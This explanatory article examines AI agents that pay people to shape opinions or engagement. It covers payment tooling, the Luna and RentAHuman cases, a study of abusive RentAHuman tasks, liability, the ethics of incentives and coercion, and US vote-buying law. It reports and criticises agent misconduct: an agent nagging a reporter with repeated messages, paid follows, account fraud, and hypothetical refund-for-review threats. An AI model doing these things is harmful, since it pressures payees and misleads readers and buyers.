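# Should an AI agent ever pay people to influence their opinions or engagement?

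## AI agents that can pay people

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that can use software tools as well as produce text. It can search the web, run code or send an email, and since about 2024 some agents can also send money. An agent's operator is the person or company that deploys it and funds its payments. The payee is the person the agent offers a reward to, who may be a user of the agent or an outsider.

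Most things an agent might pay a person to do are ordinary, such as delivering a parcel or photographing a shop front. But an agent can also pay someone to watch a video, follow an account, post a recommendation or agree with a claim. A payment for influence is anything of value offered to change what a person thinks, says publicly, pays attention to or supports. The condition of the payment is whatever the person must do, say or think to receive it.

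Companies and campaigns were paying people to influence their opinions or engagement long before AI agents existed. An agent makes this cheaper because one program can write the offer, choose the recipients, check their proof that they did what was asked, and release the money, for hundreds of people at once, without its operator reviewing any of it. There are few recorded cases of agents doing this, and many of them are publicity stunts.

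### How the money moves

The operator first gives the agent money to spend. Using the command-line tool from Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, the operator confirms their identity with a one-time password, gets a wallet address for the agent, and either transfers USDC from their own wallet or buys it by card. The sample command adds 10 USDC, about ten dollars.

The model then needs a payment tool, which is a function it can call by writing a few fields in a fixed format. LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, publishes an example for a payment service called Payman. The model fills in an amount and a destination identifier, and can add a customer number and a memo. Ordinary software reads those fields and makes the transfer to a crypto address or a bank account. On some platforms, the payee receives credits instead of money or tokens.

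A payment call doesn't have to include the condition for the payment. One of LangChain's samples has a memo about an invoice, and another has no memo. If an agent has promised someone $10 for a favourable post, the promise is in a separate chat message or task description, and the transfer could look like a refund.

The best-known payment products of late 2026 are for shopping. On 13 November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. An agent could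 hardly use this wallet to tip strangers, because it buys from businesses and needs the user's approval each time. But OpenAI expects that users will eventually set limits in advance and leave purchases entirely to the agent. Visa also has an agent wallet, Visa CLI, and PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported a new version on 23 November. Google's open standard for agent payments, AP2, has reached version 0.2, and Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login.

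Crypto wallets matter more for paying people, because the recipient needs only an address. Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, offers a wallet that lets an agent hold and send USDC, with a spending limit for each session. Coinbase lists tipping creators among the wallet's uses. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*, a guide to using the same wallet on Coinbase's Base blockchain, includes a sample instruction telling the agent to send someone 10 USDC.

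### Luna

The first well-known case of an agent rewarding members of the public came from this crypto world. Virtuals Protocol is a platform where anyone can create an AI agent and sell tokens in it, somewhat like shares. Each new agent comes with a billion tokens, which people trade. The platform's best-known agent in late 2024 was Luna, an animated performer driven by a language model, with more than 500,000 TikTok followers and a round-the-clock video stream. According to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, Virtuals Protocol let Luna trade tokens and hand out its own token, LUNA, as a reward. In one campaign, Luna sent LUNA to users who listed a wallet address in their Twitter profile. Solana Compass, a crypto information site, dates Luna's first tip to 26 October 2024 and reports that Luna also ran a drawing contest funded from its wallet and bought pictures from another AI agent at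 $1 each.

To be paid in the Twitter campaign, people had to add a wallet address to their profiles. This took only a few seconds, but it showed every visitor that they were taking part. They were paid in LUNA tokens, whose value depended on how much interest Luna attracted, so those who kept the tokens had a small reason to promote Luna. Four Pillars reports that the price climbed steeply after the transfers began and that traders went looking for the next agent to bet on.

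Four Pillars is enthusiastic about the possibility that an agent could reward behaviour it rates as valuable, people would change their behaviour to earn more, and the agent would learn from the result. Someone worried about manipulation could object to this same process.

Luna's independence is harder to establish. Both sources say Luna acted autonomously or independently, but both come from an industry with an interest in that being true. Four Pillars concedes that people still need ways to verify whether a human has intervened in an agent's actions.

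### RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents pay people to do tasks. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. People list their location, skills and hourly rate. A developer connects an agent to the site through its API (an interface that lets programs send it requests) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The agent can then message someone directly, or post an open task, called a "bounty", and choose among the applicants. The site holds the money in escrow until the worker uploads proof, typically a photograph with a time stamp or location tag, and the agent accepts it. The site then pays the worker in cryptocurrency, in credits or through the payment processor Stripe.

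By early December 2026, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. One of the first services it lists is a person holding the customer's sign on a busy corner. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, its entry in the start-up investor's directory, the company describes more practical work, such as data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, signed up as a worker soon after the launch. Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers asked for $20 an hour, then $5, and heard from no agent at either price. He then began applying for open tasks, including one that offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it. He got no reply to that application, but the offer is a clear example of paying for influence because it required both attention and a public statement.

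The next task offered $110 for taking flowers to the AI company Anthropic. An agent named Adi accepted Rogers almost immediately. The delivery was a marketing stunt for an AI start-up, and when Rogers did not pursue it, Adi sent ten follow-up messages within a day and then wrote to Rogers's work email. The last task was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, the contact changed the meeting place while Rogers was in a taxi, and then the flyers were not ready. Rogers made no money in two days, and every task had been advertising for an AI start-up.

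The ten messages deserve as much attention as the $110, because repeating an offer of money adds to whatever pressure it already puts on a person. A human recruiter gets tired or embarrassed, but a program can repeat an offer every half hour at almost no cost to its operator.

### A study of 303 tasks

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), tried to find out what RentAHuman was mostly for by counting its tasks, since one reporter's two days on the site could not show this. On 20 February 2026 they queried the site's public interface, which returns every task that nobody has hidden or deleted, and got 303 records, the oldest from 5 February. Each record gives the wording of the task, the price, the number of workers wanted and an identifier for whoever posted it. The researchers call this a convenience sample, and it covers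 an unusual period for the site, with 57.1% of the tasks dating from 9 February or earlier.

Both researchers then read all 303 tasks without seeing each other's labels. They first decided whether each task was relevant to security, meaning roughly that it looked like abuse. They disagreed on 24 tasks, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They discussed the disagreements and left out any task they couldn't agree on, which lowers the counts. They then sorted the suspect tasks into six classes, with a kappa of 0.81.

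| Class | Tasks | Example | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its hours and reporting to a web address | $10 |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Opening Gmail accounts in bulk | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account | $1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Joining a crypto exchange through a referral link | $4 |
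| Impersonation | 4 | Sitting job interviews as somebody else | $60 an hour |
| Getting past one-time passcodes | 1 | "Assistance" with a passcode | $60 |

The social media tasks are the ones in this list that pay for influence, and they are the cheapest. One offered $1 each to 500 people, so a buyer could get 500 follows from real accounts for $500. Three of the five came from an account connected through MCP and were giveaways for people who followed and commented. Mehta and Deshkumar explain that a buyer would prefer this to a network of fake accounts because social media companies have learned to spot bots by their behaviour, which accounts used by real people don't show.

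Only five of the 303 tasks were of this kind, but that number understates their reach, since that single listing accounted for about 4% of the sample's 12,049 places for workers. The count of five is also rough. The six classes add up to 35 tasks, while the same paper counts 51 abusive tasks in its trial of simple screening rules, and Mehta and Deshkumar warn that the number in each class is indicative at best.

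One of the researchers also applied for a task to follow an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent in a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application, so the poster gained a follower without paying. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost". It works because the escrow protects workers only after the poster has accepted them, and eager applicants do the task before that to prove they are willing.

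The researchers think the practice is widespread, since 35 of the 37 tasks with the status "completed" show no worker in any place. That conclusion seems hasty, because a poster who lost interest and closed the task would leave the same record, and the researchers tested only one task themselves. Still, that one case shows a problem with policing an agent by its outgoing payments, because the offer changed what somebody did in public and there was no payment to find.

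### Did agents make these offers?

Of the 303 tasks, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels (52 by API and 47 by MCP), and the other 204 came through the website. RentAHuman's server assigns each poster an identifier based on how they logged in, so a poster cannot simply choose the label. Mehta and Deshkumar rightly caution that the identifier records only how a task reached the server, not who thought of it, wrote it or agreed to pay for it.

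A task can count as programmatic even when a person made the offer. Someone might write a short script that uses an API key to post tasks they composed themselves, with no language model involved. Someone else might ask a chat assistant connected through MCP to draft a task, then change the price and approve the posting. The opposite error also occurs, because an agent that operates a web browser logs in as a human does and is counted among the 204.

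The researchers looked for further signs of automation. Among programmatic posts, 41.8% followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 16.7% of posts made on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three display names, including "Claude". Some accounts reused nearly identical titles. One set of tasks told workers to send their results to an address that exists only on the poster's computer, which makes little sense unless a program there was meant to collect them.

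Mehta and Deshkumar conclude, convincingly, that these posts were not manual. But spammers have posted from templates in bursts for decades without AI. The 32.7% is therefore a lower bound on the share of tasks that software posted, as they say, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share that an agent decided to offer.

A case from March 2026 illustrates one way people and agents can divide the work. Wilkins's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a...* describes an agent named Lobsty Klawfman that offered $270 on RentAHuman to someone who would release a lobster into the sea and film it. Its anonymous handlers said the agent had the idea itself and chose the worker, a Mexican content creator named Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, from about 70 candidates. They also said they had stepped in a few times to make sure the lobster was cared for. The agent could not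 see pictures, so they told it what was in the ones Alvarez sent, and it was reacting to a human's report when it publicly scolded him over missing footage. The payment is disputed. A post from the agent's account said the $270 had left escrow, Alvarez complained that he had worked two days for nothing, and the handlers suggested that the platform had failed.

Sources also disagree about whether agents were hiring people on RentAHuman at all. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), on the blog of a company that sells AI media tools, summarises journalist Eva Wolfangel's investigation for the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a researcher in business informatics, had downloaded RentAHuman's internal data, which anyone could access without a password. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero total bookings.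 Wolfangel also spoke to three people who had publicly said that a bot called Memeothy hired them. All three admitted that they had approached the bot, and the deals had gone through private messages on X, outside RentAHuman.

Tani, by contrast, put the number of finished jobs at more than 5,500 in Becher's March 2026 article. Part of the gap between zero and 5,500 may come from what each side counted. RentAHuman distinguishes direct bookings from open tasks, and a column for bookings might not include the open tasks. The dates could matter too, since Helm's download is from February. But a founder's round number is weak evidence, and so is a rival vendor's summary of someone else's reporting. Public information doesn't show how many people agents have hired there on their own initiative, and the number could be very small.

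### Who is the payer?

If the podcast's promoter had accepted Rogers, and Rogers had listened and tweeted but never received the $10, it would be unclear whom Rogers could pursue for the money. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an attorney licensed in Iran, leaves the question open. A contract needs parties who intended to be bound and against whom a court can enforce it. An AI agent has no legal identity, so it cannot be a party, which RentAHuman overlooks when it says that agents "hire" workers. The attorney suggests that responsibility could fall on the platform, on the agent's developer or on whichever company holds the account.

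The account's owner, usually the operator, seems the natural person to hold responsible for the agent's offers, having funded the wallet, started the agent and gained the tweet or follow. But a language model with a broad goal can make an offer that its operator never wrote, read or expected. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended or knew, and civil liability on what they could have foreseen, so the operator has an arguable defence. Jurist's commentator considers this gap in liability new because no earlier tool routinely produced instructions its user could not foresee. That may overstate how new it is, since employers have long been liable for some promises their staff made without permission. Unlike an AI agent, though, an employee who exceeds their instructions is a person the payee can also sue.

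The case against the developer is weaker if the developer only supplied the software and someone else chose the goal and provided the money. The platform is the easiest of the three to find. It holds the money in escrow and takes a cut of each payout, though its terms of service may disclaim responsibility for what agents post.

Finding an agent's operator can be difficult. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 records listed the poster's type as "human", including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Posters could also change their display names. Klawfman's handlers would not give their names even to a journalist.

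The payee may also not know what they are part of. The attorney in Jurist imagines an agent instructed to learn a person's daily routine. It asks one worker when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and whoever instructed it know what the errands are for together. An influence campaign is just as easy to divide. If an agent pays 500 people a dollar each to follow an account, each person knows only about their own payment and follow.

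The attorney proposes judging an arrangement by who actually controls it, whatever the paperwork says. The idea comes from a 1986 book by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. By this test, the payer will usually be the operator, who supplies the money and can cut it off. The commentary cites no court that has applied the test to an offer from an AI agent.

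## How to tell a payment for influence from an ordinary payment

What separates $10 for photographing a shop front from $10 for praising a podcast is the terms of the offer, not the transfer. Five questions are enough to sort most cases:

1. What is the condition of the payment?
2. Whose interest does the payment serve?
3. Does the payee know who is paying, and why?
4. Will the payment mislead anyone else?
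5. Can the payee refuse without losing anything?

The condition determines whether something is a payment for influence. The other answers help determine whether the payment is wrong, and they matter for ordinary payments too. For example, paying someone to photograph a stranger's front door is not a payment for influence, but it could still be wrong because the buyer may be planning a burglary.

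The answers don't add up to a score. Ruth Grant, a political theorist at Duke University who wrote *Strings Attached*, a 2011 book on the ethics of incentives, makes a similar point about default settings, a related way of steering people. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she says that every case raises its own issues and that no rule of thumb will settle them.

### What is the condition?

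A quick test is whether the payee would still get the money if they had reached the opposite opinion. A photographer gets $25 whether the shop is open, shut or derelict, and a survey respondent gets the same fee for answering "terrible" as for answering "excellent". But a customer who gets a $5 credit for a high rating would get nothing for a low one, so the credit pays for the opinion, or at least for expressing it.

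An agent's actions can differ from its promises. Suppose it offers $15 for any honest review, but sends further work only to people whose first review was favourable. Reviewers who compare notes will soon work out that they must write a favourable review to get more work.

The test misses some payments for attention. An offer of $20 to read an article passes, because the reader can hate the article and keep the money. It is still a payment for influence, since the payer is buying attention for a message. A paid survey also takes up someone's attention, but the payer wants to learn what the respondent thinks, not to convey a message. A survey full of leading questions is closer to paying someone to read the article.

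Grant's definition of an incentive helps distinguish a payment for influence from a wage. According to a review of *Strings Attached* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grant means a bonus that is neither the natural result of an action nor compensation that somebody deserves for it. It is also a separate prompt meant to produce a particular response, and its purpose is to get a person to choose differently than they otherwise would. The reviewer finds it unclear whether an offer has to meet all of these conditions or only some. For sorting payments, it should have to meet all of them, because every wage gets people to do things they would not do for free. By that test, the $25 for a photograph is ordinary compensation. The $10 for an approving post is a payment for influence, even though an advertiser could call it a wage for writing, because a hostile post takes just as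 long to write and would earn nothing.

### Whose interest does it serve?

Nearly every payment serves the payer's interests, so self-interest alone cannot make a payment objectionable. Grant (2006), in *Ethics and Incentives*, argues that incentives seem inherently ethical when we think of them as a form of trade, but suspect when we think of them as a form of power, like persuasion and coercion. If an incentive is a trade, we only need to check that both sides agreed freely. If it is a way of getting people to do what somebody else wants, we also need to ask whether its purpose is legitimate and how the exchange affects the character of the people involved.

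Grant's discussion of plea bargaining shows how an institution's purpose can count against a deal that both sides want. Courts exist to find the truth and do justice. When a prosecutor and a defendant agree on a lesser charge, nobody weighs the evidence, and either a guilty person gets off lightly or an innocent one accepts a punishment. The Cato Institute's reviewer correctly answers that trials also free the guilty and convict the innocent. Still, a similar objection applies to product ratings, which exist to tell buyers what earlier customers thought. If a seller and a customer bargain over a rating, they may both benefit, but the rating no longer serves that purpose. Unpaid ratings are unreliable too, but that doesn't justify making ratings less reliable.

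The relationship between the two parties also matters. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012), a paper on influence in health care, proposes looking at what the influenced person could reasonably expect from that relationship, what obligations the influencer has in it, and whether the influence would damage it by implying a lack of respect. A stranger's agent that posts a task on RentAHuman has few obligations beyond being honest and paying for the work. An assistant that somebody consults about their health, or about which phone to buy, has more. If it offers that person even $5 to look at a particular phone, it is using their trust to serve somebody else.

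### Does the payee know who is paying, and why?

For decades bioethicists have sorted influence into persuasion, manipulation and coercion, following a 1986 book by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, written with Nancy King. Persuasion works by reasoned argument, and coercion by threats of harm that the target cannot resist. Manipulation is everything in between, including tricks, flattery, slanted information and plain offers of a reward. Under this scheme, an agent that openly pays $25 for a photograph manipulates the photographer.

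Blumenthal-Barby rejects such a broad use of "manipulation", because it would mean that a professor who gives extra credit for attending a lecture is manipulating the students. The paper instead uses "nonargumentative influence", which either bypasses a person's reasoning (as a default setting does) or works against it by playing on desires. Money straddles these categories, because a person offered cash to join a weight-loss programme weighs it as one reason among others, but the cash also appeals to a desire. Blumenthal-Barby concludes that calling an influence manipulation does not settle whether it is acceptable, which seems right. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, still finds no broad philosophical theory of what manipulation means or of its moral status.

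It is more useful to find out whether the person knows that somebody is deliberately influencing them and how, and what they think, or would think, of it. Faden, Beauchamp and King look instead at how hard an influence is to resist and how much it interferes with understanding. Blumenthal-Barby points out that resistibility is the wrong measure for hidden influence, because people don't try to resist what they haven't noticed. Someone offered a dollar to follow an account can easily say no, but may not realise that the offer is part of a campaign.

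Besides giving its name, then, the agent needs to tell payees who funds the payment and what that person hopes to get from it. One check is to imagine payees reading the operator's instructions to the agent. If many of them would return the money, they did not know enough when they took it. Researchers may have good reason to withhold a survey's hypothesis until the end, since respondents who know it may give the answers they think the researchers want, but this does not justify hiding who gets the data.

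### Will it mislead anyone else?

Most of the philosophy of manipulation and coercion is about two people, one of whom may be wronging the other. A payment for a public statement also involves at least one reader, who may be wronged even if the payee is delighted to receive $10.

Grant's standard of character comes closest to covering this. It treats an incentive as suspect when it gets someone to do something they are strongly averse to, especially when the aversion is a matter of principle. One of Grant's examples is a study in which researchers offered parents of children with intellectual disabilities a place in a superior care facility if they let the researchers infect the children with hepatitis. The offer worked against the parents' wish to protect their children. In a much milder way, offering someone $10 to praise a podcast works against their reluctance to say what they don't believe.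 But if someone has no such reluctance, the money overcomes no scruple, and their followers are still no better informed. The effect on the audience therefore needs a separate question.

A paid post can mislead even when it is sincere. Suppose someone likes a podcast but wouldn't have posted about it without being paid $10. Readers would wrongly take the post as a sign that the person cared enough to recommend the podcast unprompted.

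Paying for ratings or followers misleads people in the same way. Suppose a product has 20 ratings averaging 3.5 stars, and an agent gives 20 more customers a $5 credit each for a five-star rating. The average rises to 4.25 at a cost of $100. Some of those customers may have meant their five stars, but the average now reflects the seller's budget as well as the product. Disclosure is a much weaker remedy here than for a paid post, because a star average or follower count usually has no room for a line saying that people were paid.

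### Can the payee refuse without loss?

Most discussion of this question goes back to "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes some choice less attractive, if the other person gives up that choice partly to avoid the consequence. This usually takes a threat, but an offer has the same logical form, since both attach a result to a choice. The encyclopedia's example is "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

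Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, meaning how the person would have fared without the proposal. Refusing a threat leaves them worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. Someone who turns down a holiday salesman, for example, is no worse off than if the salesman had never approached them. Now suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that the $40 refund for a broken kettle will arrive once they have deleted their bad review. This is a threat, though it looks like an offer, because the customer already has a right to the $40 and would go without it by refusing.

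The kettle example shows that the baseline has to include what ought to happen. Nozick gives the example of a slave owner who regularly beats a slave, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The slave gains compared with a usual day, but the proposal is plainly a threat because the owner should not be beating anyone. When what usually happens differs from what ought to happen, Nozick uses whichever the recipient would prefer as the baseline.

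Free benefits are harder to classify. Suppose a chat assistant has given every user some credits each morning for months, then begins to reserve them for users who rate it highly. The users expect the credits, though nobody promised them. They would prefer the baseline with credits, so by Nozick's rule this is a threat. Under the account in Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, it is not. For Wertheimer, a proposal is a threat only if refusing would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, usually because it violates a right, and it coerces only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. Users who lose a free extra are not worse off than they ought to be, and they can reasonably refuse to give a high rating. Wertheimer's is the better account of coercion, but an operator deciding whether to allow a payment can reject one that isn't coercive. Users who refuse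 here lose something they had come to count on, which is enough to make the ratings suspect.

An agent can also create the need that its offer then meets. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island who takes a job for very low pay. If the employer has been stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the job offer coercive, because it should be compared with the person's situation without that interference. An agent does something similar if it hides the ordinary refund form and then offers a partial refund in exchange for praise.

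Definitions of coercion that require intent are hard to apply to software. Faden and Beauchamp's definition, which Bloche (1996) sets out in *Beyond Autonomy*, requires someone who means to influence another person through a severe, credible and irresistible threat. A language model might send a customer a message saying that their refund is on hold until they update their review, without anybody having meant to threaten them. Other definitions, Bloche notes, depend on the experience of the person under pressure. These are easier to apply to a message that no human wrote.

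Faden and Beauchamp also don't count pressure as coercion unless somebody deliberately applies it. An agent that offers $10 to a person who can't afford dinner has not coerced them, though they will find the offer harder to refuse than most people would. But when an agent keeps repeating an offer, the agent is the source of the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives continual nagging as an example of a manipulative tactic. Adi's ten follow-up messages to the WIRED reporter fit that description, even though the reporter knew what was going on.

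### Can a payment be too generous?

Research ethicists also worry that a free and open offer may still be bad for the person who accepts it. An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads a person to misjudge a risk or act against their own settled interests. This worry is one reason many countries limit what people can receive for joining a medical trial, donating eggs or carrying a child for somebody else. An excellent offer is an undue inducement only if the person would have refused it with a clear head.

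Hardly anyone had tested whether this happens before Ambuehl (2024), *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*. The paper separates two claims that are usually made together. The first is that higher pay biases how people inform themselves. The second is that this bias harms them, so that some transactions are fine at low pay but not at high pay.

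In the larger experiment, 671 students at three American universities could earn money by eating whole insects, such as mealworms and mole crickets. Each student was randomly offered either $3 or $30. They all knew about both amounts, so nobody could take the higher one as a sign that the insects were worse. First, 400 of the students chose which of two six-minute videos to watch, one on why they might want to try eating insects and the other on why they might not. The other 271 watched no video. All the students then read a short description and decided whether to eat the insects for the money offered.

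The students saw, touched and smelled the insects only afterwards, and then stated the lowest price at which they would now eat them. The computer later picked one of each student's decisions to carry out, so everyone had a reason to answer truthfully. If a student had agreed to eat the insects for $30 and now wanted at least $45, Ambuehl counted a loss of $15.

Higher pay changed what people looked for. Among students offered $3, 81.2% chose the encouraging video, compared with 88.7% of those offered $30. The higher offer also raised acceptance from 38% to 71% among students who could watch a video, and from 36% to 59% among those who could not. Ambuehl takes the bigger rise as a sign that the videos affected decisions, but the difference between the two rises could easily be chance (p = 0.105), so the experiment is only suggestive on this point.

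The claim about harm did badly. About a fifth of choices at $3 left the student with a loss, compared with just under a tenth at $30. To decide whether a cap on pay could ever make sense, Ambuehl gave losses a weight α and gains a weight 1 − α, and permitted the transaction whenever the weighted gains were larger:

(1 − α) × total gains > α × total losses

A rule that allowed $3 and banned $30 would need a weight on losses, α, that was both below 0.183 and above 0.915, which is impossible. Losses at $3 were more than four times the gains, while at $30 the gains were about eleven times the losses. When Ambuehl allowed for the possibility that the larger offer had itself shifted the prices students named later, losses also rose with pay, but a cap still made no sense.

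The other experiment used money instead of insects. Fifty-eight students in Germany started with €110 and were offered between €20 and €80 to accept an even chance of losing €100. Before deciding, they picked one of two computerised advisers. The bold one always recommended the gamble when it was safe, and half the time when it wasn't. The cautious one always advised against a losing gamble, and half the time against a safe one. The share choosing the bold adviser rose from 29.7% when the payment was €30 or less to 47.4% when it was €70 or more. Students' average confidence that the gamble would pay off also rose, from 48.9% to 56.6%, although the payment had no effect on the odds.

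This distortion is real, but it did not justify a cap. Just under a fifth of decisions were mistaken at low pay and slightly more at high pay, while the gains grew a great deal. The evidence was statistically weak in one of the two versions of the task (p = 0.084), but a follow-up with 348 people reached the same result, including when the loss came three months after the payment. Ambuehl argues that much of the "bias" is sensible, because a person offered $30 has more to lose by wrongly saying no than a person offered $3, and so has good reason to look harder for reasons to say yes.

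Ambuehl recommends field experiments before changing the rules, and paying students to eat crickets is quite different from paying women to donate eggs. Still, these results are a warning that an agent making small payments shouldn't rely on a low price to protect the people it pays, since it was the $3 offers that left most people worse off.

Ambuehl measured harm only to the people who took the money, so the findings are less reassuring about payments for influence. If an agent pays someone to approve of a podcast and that person looks for its good points, they may do well from the deal while their readers get a one-sided account. The biased search harms those readers even if the money never changes what the payee sincerely believes.

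### Take it or leave it

*Strings Attached*, a Times Higher Education review of Grant's book, presents the liberal reply to these concerns, which Grant then answers. The reply is that an incentive is a voluntary trade that a person can take or leave, so it is hard to see the harm. Ambuehl and Ockenfels, in *The Ethics of Incentivizing the Uninformed*, note that economists often favour incentives because an offer adds to a person's choices. Some even support paying living organ donors, arguing that it would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

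The reply is right about many payments. Suppose the agent offers the $20 for reading an article and says who is paying and why. An adult who accepts gives up half an hour on terms they understand, and they could have declined without losing anything. It would be condescending to object on their behalf.

Grant would object even to paying someone $20 to read an argument. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview, Grant says that mice in a maze can also choose to go left or right, and that incentives treat people as reactive rather than fully rational. Grant adds that studies show people tend to feel insulted when an incentive replaces persuasion. But the $20 only gets someone to read the argument, which still has to persuade them. Grant's objection is much stronger against paying for agreement, because then the money replaces the argument altogether.

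The reply that nobody is worse off fails when its own conditions don't hold. A person who doesn't know who is behind an offer is not informed, and a customer whose refund depends on praise should be able to get the refund without giving it. The reply also fails when the payment harms people outside the bargain, because the consent of two people cannot establish that nobody else is worse off. Readers of a paid post never agreed to the bargain, and neither did the customers who praised the product without being paid. Once people learn that praise is for sale, they will believe those customers less.

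### Six cases

The table gives the answers for six payments as an agent would typically make them.

| Payment | Condition | Main beneficiary | Does the payee know who pays and why? | Does it mislead others? | Does refusing cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 for a photograph of a shop | A picture, whatever it shows | Operator | Often only roughly | No | No |
| Refund | None, if the money is due | Customer | Yes | No | There is nothing to refuse |
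| Survey fee | Answers, whatever they are | Whoever uses the results | If the survey names its sponsor | Not if the results are reported fairly | No |
| $20 to read an article, no view required | Attention | Usually whoever wants it read | If the agent says so | No | No |
| $5 credit for a high rating | A favourable opinion | Seller | Yes | Yes, later buyers | Only if the credit was due anyway |
| $10 for an approving post | Public praise | Promoter | Sometimes | Yes, especially if the post hides the payment | No |

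The photograph, the refund and the survey fee are ordinary payments, but small changes to the terms can change that. If the photographer has to post the picture and tag the shop, the $25 also buys publicity. If the customer has to withdraw a complaint to get the refund, the offer becomes a threat to withhold it. The survey is the easiest to corrupt without anyone noticing. An agent could invite only customers who had already left good ratings, pay them all the same fee, and publish the result as "92% satisfied". The figure would be misleading even though every respondent had answered honestly.

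Paying someone $20 to read the article is a payment for influence, but it passes on every other count if the agent is open about the source of the money. The agent will probably want to check that the person read the article, and the obvious way is a short quiz, which can go wrong. A question like "What does the writer claim about nuclear power?" tests whether the person read it. But "Why is nuclear power safe?" has a correct answer only for people who agree, so anyone who wants the $20 will give that answer even if they disagree.

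The rating credit is the smallest of the six payments and among the hardest to defend. All the harm falls on later buyers who see only the average rating. The customer and seller do each other no wrong, because the customer understands the credit and can usually refuse it.

The agent can fix at least part of the problem with the approving post by paying for the payee's honest opinion, good or bad, and having the post mention the $10. The payment then no longer depends on praise, and readers can take it into account when they judge the post. The promoter is still buying public attention, and might reasonably decide not to spend $10 on an honest opinion.

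## Payments for votes and other political acts

Suppose a civic group gives an agent $500 and asks it to get more young people to vote. The agent might offer a $5 credit to anyone who sends a photograph of their "I voted" sticker, whichever candidate they chose. In the United States, making or accepting that offer can be a federal crime. But vote-buying law covers only some of the political acts an agent might pay for.

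### What the law forbids

One of the two federal statutes that matter most is Section 10307(c) of Title 52 of the US Code. According to the text in Civic Source's *Section 10307*, it is a crime to pay or offer to pay someone for registering or voting, or to accept such a payment. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The statute applies whenever a federal candidate is on the ballot, so a group that cares only about a school board race can still break it if a Senate race is on the same ballot.

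An offer to pay is enough for a violation, even if nobody accepts it. If the agent messages 500 people and nobody replies, it has still made 500 offers, none of which will appear in its payment records.

The reward can be small, and it doesn't have to be money. Inside Political Law (2012), a blog on American election law, warns that free pizza, coffee, T-shirts or ice cream for voters can fall under the same restrictions as cash. The Justice Department counts anything of monetary value, including liquor and lottery chances. Platform credits and crypto tokens would presumably count too, since people can spend or sell them. A café that gives everyone free coffee on election day is legally much safer than one that asks to see an "I Voted" sticker, because customers don't have to vote to get it.

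The payer must also intend the payment to induce or reward the act. The law allows free rides to the polls and paid time off to vote, which make voting easier without rewarding it. An agent could book someone a taxi to the polling station. But if it sent $15 "for a taxi" to someone who lives across the road from the station, a prosecutor could reasonably call the money a reward.

Paying people to register to vote is banned even if the payer favours no candidate and has no selfish motive. *Can Nonprofits Provide Incentives to Individuals to Register to Vote* (2018), an Alliance for Justice factsheet for charities and campaign groups, says that nonprofits cannot offer such incentives and that the ban also covers individuals and unions. This is probably the rule a well-meaning agent is most likely to break, because paying people to vote sounds like a public service.

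The other statute, Section 597 of Title 18 (U.S. Code, *Expenditures to influence voting*, 2023), forbids spending money, or offering to, to get someone to vote, not vote, or vote for or against any candidate. It also forbids soliciting or accepting the money in return for a vote. The maximum prison term is one year, or two if the violation was willful. Section 597 covers paying people not to vote, which Section 10307(c) doesn't mention, but it doesn't cover registration, as Section 10307(c) does.

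Both statutes apply to the payee as well as the payer. An agent that pays 500 people $1 each to vote could expose all 500 to prosecution, and few of them would suspect it. That is a strong reason for the agent to refuse even if its operator is willing to take the risk.

An operator who instructs an agent to "give $5 to everyone who votes" knows what the money is for. If the operator asked only for higher turnout and the model came up with the payment, a prosecutor would have a harder case against the operator, at least until the operator read the messages offering the payment and let them continue.

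### What a secret ballot changes

When the ballot is secret, a buyer cannot see which candidate a voter chose. Someone could take $20 from an agent, vote for the other side and say they had kept their promise. No court would help the agent's operator recover the money.

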